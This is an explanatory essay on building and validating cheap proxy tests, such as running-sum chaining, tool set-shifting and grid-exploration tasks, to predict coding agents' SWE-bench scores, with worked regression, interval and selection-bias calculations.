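A model can carry an old error forward without making any new ones. Serval changed the counter in Qwen3-8B's history to 10 more than its true value. In all 20 runs, the model made each later update correctly but continued from the wrong number, so every later count was wrong. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. Self-conditioning is the stronger claim that the updates themselves get worse.

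*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found a similar decline in a different test. Models followed a list of rules such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk" and reported the new state after each move. The researchers scored each move from the state the model had last reported, so one error did not make later correct moves count as wrong. The smaller Qwen models still became less accurate over successive turns. The researchers did not alter the histories, however, so length alone could explain the decline.

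There is some evidence of the effect in programming. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small models that saw their own failed program with models that made a fresh attempt at the same short Python problem. Seeing the failed program lowered scores by 6.1 percentage points, while seeing a similar amount of correct code from other problems did not lower them. The harm appeared in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and had mostly disappeared at 7 billion, so it may not affect the much larger models that people use as coding agents. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions and found that more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

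Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. These judgements are subjective, and an agent that repeats a bad action may not know a better one.

An agent's mistakes also differ from a wrong running total because they change things outside the conversation. If an agent breaks a file, deleting the mistake from its history leaves the file broken. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 planning tasks just after an agent had entered a wrong value, then had other models take over. When they rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the environment,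 the share of remaining targets that the models got right fell from 50% to 44%. A note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content.

In the running-sum test, a history without errors is always better, but for a coding agent, the record of an error can be the only sign that something needs repair. A chaining test meant to resemble software work should therefore give mistakes lasting effects and let the model find and undo them.

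### Steps per turn and written reasoning

A 100-step test can give the model one key in each of 100 turns or all 100 keys in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues varied the number of keys per turn but kept the total number of steps fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best at either extreme and badly in between. A model's score at one number of keys per turn is therefore weak evidence of its score at another.

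Many short turns are closer to how a coding agent works, and they force the model to take the steps in order. If a model received all the keys at once, it could in theory learn to add them in parallel. To guard against this, Sinha and colleagues built a second version in which the model multiplies a chain of two-by-two matrices, which is much harder to do in parallel. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices.

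Short turns raise the cost of a test because the model has to re-read a growing history every time. In Serval's ledger, the prompt reached about 5,900 tokens by step 100. At that rate of growth, the model reads roughly 4.5 million tokens in total over a 400-step run, though a cache can supply most of them at a lower price. A long chaining test may therefore not be cheaper than a few real tasks, and anyone proposing one as a proxy should compare the prices.

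The amount of material the model must search also needs to stay constant as the test gets longer. If a longer version also has a bigger dictionary, its scores mix the effects of length and search. Samiei and colleagues tested two sets of 80 rules. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash still had 100% task accuracy on the set with 40 states and 2 possible actions, but only about 50% on the set with 2 states and 40 actions, perhaps because there it had to pick one rule from 40 that looked alike.

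Turning reasoning off makes a test cheaper and makes errors appear within a few steps, but it also changes which models score well. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a tracking capacity of 97 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 for GPT-5.4 when they answer immediately. With reasoning on, both reach 300, although the interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 8 to 950. If the agents reason during their SWE-bench runs, the proxy should use the same reasoning setting so that it ranks the models under the conditions in which they are run. With reasoning off, it is safer to ask for one step per turn. In Samiei and colleagues' test, accuracy collapsed when the model had to make two moves at once, and turning reasoning on restored much of it.

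### Tools

A code tool can make the running-sum test trivial. The model copies the dictionary into a Python variable `d` and runs one line in each turn:

`total += sum(d[k] for k in keys)`

Python then does the lookups and additions exactly, however many keys there are, and stores the total between turns, so the test only measures whether the model can write that line and pass it the right keys. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes the same advantage on mathematical problems, where running calculations in an interpreter avoids the errors that often spoil long written reasoning.

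Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, answer a similar objection to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs that a short program can solve. They want to know how systems built on language models cope with more and more steps, so it doesn't matter that a program would do better. This is a good reason to ban tools when studying the model itself, but it is less convincing when predicting the score of a coding agent, which can use its command line for this kind of mechanical work.

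A compromise is to provide tools that each do only a small part of the job. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. Each tool performed one operation without error, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly through 196 dependent calls. A general Python tool would have ruined the test because the model could have used it to compute MD5 in one line.

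The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b produced the correct fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs (62%) it finished with one provider. At 99% accuracy per call, the expected rate would be only 14%. But another 71 runs with that provider ended without an answer. Some of these were aborted development runs, so the true success rate is uncertain, but 62% overestimates how often a new run would succeed.

Pai and Xian also found that the model usually failed when they removed its earlier reasoning from its history. In the running-sum test, however, deleting earlier reasoning may have helped protect the Qwen3 models from their own errors. These findings can both be true because the models and tasks were different. Researchers who run a chaining test should record both whether reasoning was on and what the software keeps in the history.

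The scaffold can change the result even more. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. It used a fresh call for every move, showed the model only what that move required, and sampled answers until one was ahead of the others by *k* votes. If the votes are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing correctly is

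1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 99% and a lead of four votes, the system would make about one error in 96 million steps. The horizon would rise from 69 steps to about 67 million with no change to the model. *LEAD* (2026) also found that isolating the steps improved reliability more than just shortening the history.

Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, where Gemma 3 12B made only small gains. All the votes were based on the same history, so earlier mistakes could affect every vote. Voting is also a poor fit for software repair, since nobody can list the correct steps in advance and many different patches may be right. Still, horizon length depends on both the model and its scaffold, just as a SWE-bench score does.

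### Fresh items and the right length

A program can generate new running-sum items without limit, so no model can have memorised the answers, as some have for SWE-bench Verified. Sinha and colleagues drew new values for every run and gave each model the same runs, which makes comparisons less noisy. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar items, and the model might then improve on the test without improving at anything else. The researchers acknowledge that such training could change their results.

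A test that is too short puts all good models near the ceiling. Take two models with step accuracies of 99.9% and 99.95%, each tested on 100 runs:

| Length of run | Task accuracy at 99.9% | Task accuracy at 99.95% | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 steps | 36.8% | 60.6% | 23.9 points | 6.9 points |

The gap could easily be due to chance at 100 steps, but at 1,000 steps it is more than three times its standard error. However, a model with 99% step accuracy would almost never finish 1,000 steps without a mistake, so a test that used only that length could not separate the weaker models from one another.

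Pakhomov and colleagues dealt with this problem by trying to adjust the difficulty until each model succeeded 25% to 75% of the time. A proxy test needs the same items for every model, so a better solution is to include several lengths and estimate each model's horizon from all of them. *PetriBench* (2026), which tests how well models track changing states, shows the benefit of several difficulty levels. On one group of problems, at the highest reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5%, 91.8% and 72.2% as the problems got harder, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 64.8%, 44.5% and 22.2%. The easiest level distinguishes weaker models from one another, and the hardest keeps the best model well below a perfect score.

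The test should also require an answer with many possible values, such as a running total, so that a guess is almost never right. On another group of PetriBench problems, several models scored about 50% at every level, the score expected from guessing between two answers. Format errors should be counted separately because they can look like failures of execution. Qwen3-8B often wrote a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the space for the answer, and Sinha and colleagues marked it wrong because the model was using the space to calculate.

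### The missing link to software work

Sinha and colleagues did not correlate their scores with SWE-bench, and nobody appears to have done so since. The link between the running-sum test and software repair is inferred from the fact that long tasks consist of many steps, so a model that makes fewer errors per step should complete more long tasks. The researchers regard progress on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

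Coding agents may not even need the skill that a chaining test measures. They can do much of the exact bookkeeping with a command line, and running the code can reveal a mistake in time to fix it. The test also supplies the plan, while an agent repairing a fault must work out which file to open and what is wrong with it. The history in a running-sum test is also unusually clean, whereas an agent's history is full of command output and code that turn out not to matter. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the counter that had never failed went wrong in all 20 runs. A model could therefore do well on a clean chaining test and still lose track in a real project.

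*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how deep a chain of changes twelve models could track. Its eight kinds of task included 500 items from SWE-bench that required tracking state across several files. The small model o3-mini reached the greatest depth, 31, ahead of the larger o3 at 29 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 27. But o3-mini would probably not rank first at software repair, so chaining and coding scores may rank models differently. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, and their limits may be higher.

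The single-turn results for GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also too few to show whether chaining scores predict SWE-bench scores. A test unrelated to SWE-bench would rank four models in the same order as SWE-bench one time in 24 by chance. A useful check would need chaining scores for many more models, SWE-bench scores from a single scaffold, and the same reasoning settings on both tests.

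## Building tests of adaptability, persistence and dexterity

The running-sum test supplies a plan that never needs to change. An agent repairing software has to make its own plan and drop it when a search finds nothing or a repair fails. In a study presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Brown and colleagues built tests of this skill and compared the results with SWE-bench scores.

### Three skills upstream of long tasks

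They hypothesize that an agent needs persistence, dexterity and adaptability before it can do long autonomous work reliably. In the ordinary sense of the words, persistence is working towards a goal over many steps, dexterity is carrying out each action accurately, and adaptability is changing course when circumstances change.

Testing the skills separately is useful because a long task mixes many of them. An agent that is good at two of the three could still fail nearly every long task, and its score would not show how close it was to succeeding. If the missing skill then improved, the score could jump with little warning, but separate tests might show the skill improving before the jump.

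The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests for precursors. One group of autonomy tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities". The essay *toward a taxonomy of cognitive benchmarks for agentic agis* proposes measuring the mental capacities behind agentic behaviour and draws its first list partly from developmental psychology, the study of how abilities emerge as children grow. Experiments designed for young children are appealing models for a proxy test because they require little knowledge.

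Brown and colleagues wrote programs that generate simple tasks for each skill, which guards against memorised answers, as in the running-sum test.

### The comparison with SWE-bench

The adaptability test, a simple test based on developmental psychology, predicted SWE-bench scores best, with a correlation of 0.95. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit on the other score accounts for, which is about 90% for the adaptability test and more than 64% for each of the other three.

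The abstract doesn't include the name of the adaptability task or the experiment behind it. It also omits the number of models, the scaffold and the version of SWE-bench, so readers can't tell from the abstract how much the 0.95 correlation depends on the choice of models. A correlation based on only a few models can be very uncertain.

Brown and colleagues describe only certain tests as unusually predictive. The best of several tests usually predicts less well on new models, because it ranked first partly by luck. The abstract also links only the best test to a particular skill, adaptability, so the result supports adaptability as a predictor but gives no separate evidence for persistence or dexterity.

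A test of about 10 steps correlated strongly with many other tests that take hundreds. An agent rereads its growing history at each step, so if each step adds the same amount of text, a 300-step run has 30 times as many steps as a 10-step run but involves reading about 800 times as much text, before any discount for cached text. It is unclear from the abstract whether this short test was the adaptability test, or whether SWE-bench was among the longer tests it correlated with.

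Brown and colleagues' predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct, but this is less impressive because their error bars were wide. An interval from 20% to 80%, for example, would contain most agents' scores but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The researchers call the method preliminary and suggest testing more models on more generated tasks.

Four studies from 2026 test similar skills in newer models. None appears to compare its scores with a coding benchmark, but they show in much more detail how to build such a test and what can go wrong.

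### Tools that silently stop working

In psychology, set-shifting means dropping a rule that no longer works and adopting another. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, from 1948, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as matching colours, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaces the cards with tools.

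In the main version, an agent handles requests to schedule meetings, using three groups of five tools. All 15 tools do the same job and have neutral descriptions, but only one group works at a time. Calls to the others return a bare failure message. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The software then continues the same session in three branches. In the first, A starts working again. In the second, C works for the first time. The third is a control, in which B keeps working.

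The following example uses an invented agent in the branch where C starts working after turn 40.

| Turn | Working group | Groups the agent calls | Share of calls to the working group | Task completed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B | B | 1 | Yes |
| 41 | C | B | 0 | No |
| 42 | C | B, A, C | 1/3 | Yes |
| 43 | C | C | 1 | Yes |

After the change, the agent makes five calls, two of them to C, so its share is 0.40. It completes two of its three tasks. Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, is the product of the shares after each change. If the agent's share after the earlier change from A to B was 0.50, its set-shifting accuracy is 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20.

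That score can be misleading, because an agent that calls every group completes its tasks but gets a low share. The table below shows both measures for four models, along with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks. The completion rates cover the period after the change to group C at turn 40.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Tasks completed after the change to C | Average set-shifting accuracy | Same, with advice in the prompt |
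|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44 | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 36 | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Completion ranks the models in the same order as the index, a Spearman correlation of 1, while set-shifting accuracy has a correlation of exactly 0 with the index. Four models are too few to establish either relationship, but the difference shows how much a proxy can depend on its scoring rule. Completion is the more natural choice for predicting SWE-bench scores, because SWE-bench also scores the final result, regardless of how many extra commands the agent runs.

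The last column shows the effect of adding an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, so its low score had reflected its default behavior, not an inability to switch. MiMo-V2.5 barely changed. Adding the instruction changes what the test measures, from what an agent does unprompted to whether it can carry out a simple policy. Researchers should decide which they want to measure before they compare models.

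When A started working again at turn 40, MiMo-V2.5 sent 82% of its calls to the working group. The share was only 40% in the control branch, where B kept working, and 17% when C took over. The model seems to have kept favoring the group it had used first. In a test that only switched back and forth between two options, this habit could have looked like adaptability.

Such tests need many runs, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results show. The model tended to settle on one group early, and then sent nearly all its calls to the working group in some runs and almost none in others. Even with 16 runs, its average accuracy after the change to C was 0.38 ± 0.18.

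### Searching without going in circles

An agent that drops a failing approach still has to find a better one. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates this search for new information (exploration) from the use of what the agent already knows (exploitation).

The agents move around a grid that they can only partly see. Some cells contain subtasks with meaningless names such as YK2A, and an agent must complete some subtasks before it can complete others. If it finds a subtask too early, it has to remember the location and come back. It succeeds if it completes the final subtask within a limited number of steps.

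Measuring mistakes is difficult because several routes may be sensible. The researchers therefore count a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would include it. What counts as reasonable depends on the situation:

- If no known subtask is ready to complete, the agent should approach a cell it hasn't visited. A wasted move is an exploration error.
- If the final subtask is ready, the agent should go straight to it. A wasted move is an exploitation error.
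- If another subtask is ready and there are still unvisited cells, the agent may do either. A wasted move counts as both kinds of error.

Measuring distance alone misses some wasted moves. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with unvisited cells at both ends and keeps stepping back and forth between two cells in the middle. Each step brings it closer to one end, so each looks useful. The researchers therefore add a second rule that penalises new loops and repeated visits after the agent last made progress. The rule allows two crossings between the same pair of cells, enough to go somewhere and return, and counts the third as an error.

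Across 13 models, a linear fit to the logarithm of exploration error explained 94.7% of the variation in success rates, compared with 0.6% for exploitation error. An agent can't finish if it never finds the necessary subtasks, however efficiently it uses the ones it has found.

An R² of 0.947 corresponds to a correlation of about -0.97, slightly stronger than the 0.95 that Brown and colleagues found. It is much weaker evidence for a proxy, though, because a proxy has to predict success at a different task. Park and colleagues measured errors and success in the same grid environments, where wasted moves use up the step limit, so their result explains why agents fail at this particular task.

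The scores also depended heavily on the scaffold. When the agents were given an organised record of what they had found, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 11 points to 4. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from how well each model kept track of the map. A coding agent can partly handle the same task by taking notes or listing the project's files again.

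Meaningless names prevent models from relying on prior knowledge, but they also make the test less like programming, where a file called `validators.py` is an obvious place to look for a faulty validator. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the meaningless names with steps in cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. A test of pure exploration may therefore rank models differently from one in which they can use what they know. Someone building a proxy for SWE-bench could include both kinds of item and check which better predicts SWE-bench scores.

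The grids are also too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 100% success, even though Gemini explored more in the second half of its runs. Separating models at this level would require larger maps with more complicated dependencies, which the map generator can produce.

### Many changes at once

A coding agent may face several difficulties at once, such as incomplete information, misleading output and a changing environment. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines such difficulties in a single game. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the surrounding five-by-five area, and some of what it sees may be wrong. Hazards spread, moves sometimes fail, and the game periodically moves the agent to another place. The agent can scan a wider area,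 but this uses energy.

Some tiles follow a hidden rule that the agent has to work out by experiment. If the agent interacts with one while its energy is high, the tile produces a key fragment half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard.

Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The table shows the percentage of games they won.

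| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning off) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking changes with grid size. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute this to the models' different strategies, but chance could explain much of it. With 50 games, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Averaged over all three sizes, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 38% and 41% of their games, which is too close to rank them. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 600 games per model.

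The researchers also varied one difficulty at a time and found some odd patterns. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because the moves helped it explore. But each of these results comes from only five games. At a true win rate of 50%, the standard error would be 22 percentage points, so the individual peaks and dips are very weak evidence about the models.

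The timing of the changes weakens the test of adaptability. The environment shifts every 25 steps, but the agent's own abilities, such as how reliably it moves, change only every 100. Winning games lasted 85 steps or fewer on average for every model except Qwen3, which won only one game. Most wins therefore probably came before the agent's abilities first changed. Ye's fixed schedule avoids this problem because every run continues long past each change.

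### Knowing when to stop checking

A persistent agent can also waste its effort. A software test may fail at random, so rerunning it can be sensible, but an agent that only reruns the test will never find the fault. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) studied the choice between repeating a test and trying something new, using simulated laboratory experiments. Each experiment gives a noisy measurement of a candidate's quality, and the agent must divide a fixed budget between trying new candidates and re-testing promising ones.

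Three of the five models used most of the budget on re-testing. In a landscape of invented candidates, another model made the opposite mistake of relying on single measurements, and every model made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy. A score that counted only re-tests would rank these models by persistence, although both too many and too few led to poor choices.

The cause of the re-testing matters too. When Karim and Keon gave the agents a list of untried candidates, the models that had re-tested too much re-tested less. On real protein data, two of them also made much better final choices. They had apparently been repeating experiments because they had run out of new ideas. A coding agent that keeps editing the same file could have the same problem, and a test that offered a list of other files in some runs would help reveal it.

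### Making the missing comparison

Park and colleagues' grid test may be the easiest of the four to compare with a coding benchmark, because 13 models from several developers already have scores on it. Running each model once on SWE-bench Verified, with the same scaffold, would cost about $7,700 if they all cost as much to run as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and less if the smaller models are cheaper. Researchers could then test whether exploration error predicts software repair better than success rate on the grids. They should also record each model's scores on a broad set of other benchmarks, because general ability alone could produce a high correlation.

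## Fitting the prediction and stating its uncertainty

Once the same models have scores on a proxy and on SWE-bench, fitting a line takes seconds. Working out how far to trust the line is harder, because there are usually few models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose calibration models whose scores span the range in which predictions are needed.
2. Run the proxy and the target under fixed settings.
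3. Fit a line or curve to the two sets of scores.
4. Test the fit on held-out models.
5. Publish every prediction with an interval.

### A worked example with six models

Predictions are much more reliable within the range of the calibration models' scores than outside it. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from 50 of the benchmark's questions. When they drew the calibration models at random from the whole pool, every more elaborate method beat a simple average of the 50 results on more than half of the 19 benchmarks. When they fitted the methods on weaker models and predicted the scores of the strongest ones, most methods no longer beat the simple average. A newly released model is often stronger than every calibration model, so the calibration set should include the strongest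 models available.

Suppose researchers run six models, each from a different developer, with the same scaffold, budget and reasoning settings. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Proxy score | Target score | Prediction from all six | Error | Prediction when held out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 20.5 | 1.5 | 18.6 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 35 | 30 | 31.5 | 1.5 | 32.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 50 | 41 | 42.5 | 1.5 | 42.8 | 1.8 |
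| 4 | 60 | 52 | 49.8 | 2.2 | 49.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 75 | 58 | 60.7 | 2.7 | 62.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 85 | 70 | 68.0 | 2.0 | 66.2 | 3.8 |

The usual method, least squares, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The average proxy score is 54.2 and the average target score is 45.5. For each model, the researchers multiply its distance from the first average by its distance from the second, and the six products add up to 2,172.5. The squared distances from the average proxy score add up to 2,970.8. The slope is 2,172.5 / 2,970.8, or 0.73. The line passes through both averages, which puts its starting value at 5.9:

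predicted target score = 5.9 + 0.73 × proxy score.

The Pearson correlation is 0.99. For a new model with a proxy score of 70, the line predicts a target score of 57.

In the leave-one-out test, the researchers remove model 1, fit a line to the other five and use it to predict model 1. They then put model 1 back, remove model 2, and so on. The mean absolute error is 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 when they fit the line to all six models.

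A baseline that predicts the average target score of the other five models has an error of 17.4 points. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020) used the same baseline for left-out models and describes it as fairly strong, because other models' results show how hard a dataset is.

A stricter test than leave-one-out fits only on older models and predicts newer ones, as in real use. Leave-one-out lets later models help predict earlier ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. It fitted on the first group to predict the second, then on the first two to predict the third, and so on.

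The last step is the prediction interval. For a new model with proxy score *x*, the distance from the prediction to either end of the interval is

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − average proxy score)² / 2,970.8).

Here *n* is the number of calibration models, and *s* measures how far models typically fall from the line. The squared errors add up to 22.8. Dividing by 4 (six models minus the two numbers fitted, the slope and the starting value) and taking the square root gives *s* = 2.39 points. The multiplier *t* is 2.78 for a 95% interval with six models. Under the square root, the 1 covers the new model's own scatter, and the other two terms cover uncertainty about the line, which grows as *x* moves away from the average. At a proxy score of 70, the calculation is

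2.78 × 2.39 × √(1 + 0.167 + 0.084) = 7.4 points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 50 to 64. It relies on the true relation being linear, the scatter being roughly normal and similar along the whole line, and the models being independent of one another.

### Why the interval is so wide

The six models lie close to the line, but six are too few to show how closely new models will follow it. The data are compatible with a true scatter between 1.4 and 6.9 points. The multiplier of 2.78 allows for this uncertainty, and it would fall towards 1.96 with many models. Uncertainty about the line itself widens the prediction interval by another 12%.

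With 30 models, the same scatter and a similar spread of proxy scores, the interval would be about ±5.0 points. With an unlimited number of models, it would still be ±4.7. The remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the target score and from differences between models that the proxy doesn't measure, and adding calibration models can't remove either.

The prediction is still useful. Without the proxy, a 95% interval based only on the six target scores would be about ±50 points. An interval of ±7 is narrow enough to distinguish a model predicted at 57 from one predicted at 35, but not from one predicted at 60.

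Wide intervals also occur in much larger datasets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some, and predicted those from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, but the 90% intervals were about 27 points wide because they have to cover occasional large errors. On 23 benchmarks with many known scores, the typical 80% interval narrowed from 32 points to 23 when the method could use 20 other models' scores on the same benchmark instead of 5.

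These intervals come from the errors on held-out scores, an approach called conformal prediction, which doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve. The simplest version needs at least 19 held-out errors for a 95% interval, so it wouldn't work with six models.

Another approach is the bootstrap, in which researchers draw models at random from the calibration set, with repeats allowed, and refit the line thousands of times. Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 draws for their forecasts. The variation between refitted lines shows only how uncertain the line is, so a forecast for a single new model also has to include the scatter of individual models around the line. In the example, the standard formula gives ±3.3 points for the line alone and ±7.4 points with the scatter included.

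### Straight lines and logit scales

A straight-line fit can predict impossible benchmark scores, below 0% or above 100%. This problem is most obvious when the proxy has no fixed limits. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, predicted SWE-bench Verified scores from Elo ratings, which rank models by users' votes between pairs of answers and have no maximum. They fitted an S-shaped curve that flattens towards both ends.

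One way to get such a curve is to convert each target score to its logit, ln(score / (100 − score)), fit a straight line to the logits, and convert the predictions back to percentages. Adding 1 to the logit raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. For the six invented models, the fitted line is logit = −1.92 + 0.0317 × proxy score. The table compares the two fits as if the proxy score had no limits.

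| Proxy score | Straight line | Logit fit |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 42.5% | 41.7% |
| 70 | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| 100 | 79.0% | 77.7% |
| 130 | 101.0% | 90.1% |

The straight-line and logit fits differ by about 1 point at most within the range of the calibration models, so these data can't show which is right. A straight line is fine when every score lies between about 20% and 80%. A logit scale is better when some models score close to 0% or 100%, or when the prediction has to extend that far. Its intervals also stay between 0% and 100%, and become lopsided near the ends.

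The logit scale magnifies small differences near 0% and 100%. The step from 1% to 2% is as large in logits as the step from 50% to 67%, yet on a 500-task benchmark it is only five tasks. A few lucky passes by a weak model could therefore change the slope of the fitted line, unless the fit gives less weight to scores near these extremes. The logit is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos move such scores slightly towards 50% before converting them.

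The curve should also level off at the highest score that agents can realistically reach on the benchmark. If broken tests make 16% of the tasks practically impossible, a curve that climbs towards 100% will overestimate the best models' scores.

The exact choice of curve seems to matter little. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got median errors between 4.62 and 4.66 points with the logit, a similar curve called the probit, and a method based only on ranks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) modelled scores with the beta distribution, which is also limited to a fixed range. Its predictions were slightly less accurate than those of a simpler method.

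### What a correlation of 0.95 proves

A correlation from a few models is itself an uncertain estimate. The standard way to find its interval is to convert the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.95 and eight models, *z* is 1.83 and the 95% interval is 1.83 ± 1.96/√5, or 0.96 to 2.71. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.99.

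Eight models is only an illustration, since Brown and colleagues don't state in their abstract how many models their correlation of 0.95 is based on. With 30 models, the interval would be 0.90 to 0.98.

A proxy at the low end of the eight-model interval predicts target scores much less accurately than one at the high end. The typical scatter around the line is the standard deviation of the target scores multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). If that standard deviation is 15 points, the scatter is about 2 points at a correlation of 0.99, 5 points at 0.95 and 10 points at 0.74.

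The interval also assumes that the researchers chose the proxy before they saw the results. Suppose they try ten proxies that are unrelated to the target and to one another. Each has a 5% chance of reaching the usual level of statistical significance, which for eight models requires a correlation of about 0.71 in either direction. The chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

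Picking the best of ten unrelated proxies is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.95 by luck. With eight models, an unrelated proxy would show a correlation of at least 0.95, positive or negative, about once in 3,300 tries, so the chance that at least one of ten would is about 0.3%. The more realistic danger is that a decent proxy looks excellent. If ten proxies all had a true correlation of 0.80 with the target, the best of them would typically show about 0.94 in a sample of eight models, then fall back towards 0.80 on new models.

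Researchers who test many relationships can require stronger evidence for each. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For ten proxies and eight models, it raises the required correlation from 0.71 to 0.87. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran 32 tests of what makes scores hard to predict and used a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. These corrections help decide whether a relationship exists, but the best proxy's measured correlation will still be too high on average.

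### Choosing the proxy inside each round

A leave-one-out test can measure the cost of picking a winner, provided the researchers pick it again in every round. With ten proxies and eight models, each round goes as follows:

1. Set one model aside, including its target score.
2. Calculate the ten correlations from the other seven models and choose the best proxy.
3. Fit the line for that proxy on the same seven models.
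4. Predict the model that was set aside and record the error.

Different rounds may choose different proxies, so the average error describes the whole procedure the researchers will apply to a new model, which includes both choosing a proxy and fitting a line. If the choice changes often, the data aren't enough to identify a best proxy.

If the proxy is chosen once, using all eight models, and the leave-one-out test is run only on the line, every held-out model has helped to choose the proxy that predicts it. Medical researchers had the same problem when they searched thousands of genes for signs of disease in a few dozen patients. *Molecular signatures from omics data* warns that choosing genes using all the patients before testing can produce perfect test results even when the patients' diagnoses are random.

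Tuning a method on its test results causes a similar error. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated random data for 40 imaginary patients, each with 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to the diagnosis, so any method should have been wrong half the time. They tried many settings of a standard classifier and kept the one with the lowest leave-one-out error. In 38% of the random datasets, that error was below 30%. When they repeated the tuning inside each round of an outer test, the estimated error was close to the true one.

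The same rule covers every choice that depends on the scores, such as whether to use a logit scale or which version of the proxy's scoring rule to keep. Song and colleagues follow it by selecting their questions afresh in each round. But some choices can't be repeated. If researchers redesign a game because its first version didn't track SWE-bench, all the models they looked at have influenced the design. A fair test then needs models they hadn't looked at, ideally ones released later.

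Fitting many proxies at once creates a similar problem, because a formula with enough adjustable weights can match any small set of scores. Song and colleagues tried the lasso, a standard method that selects and weights questions in one step. It matched the SWE-bench Verified scores of all 14 models perfectly, but its leave-one-out predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the real scores.

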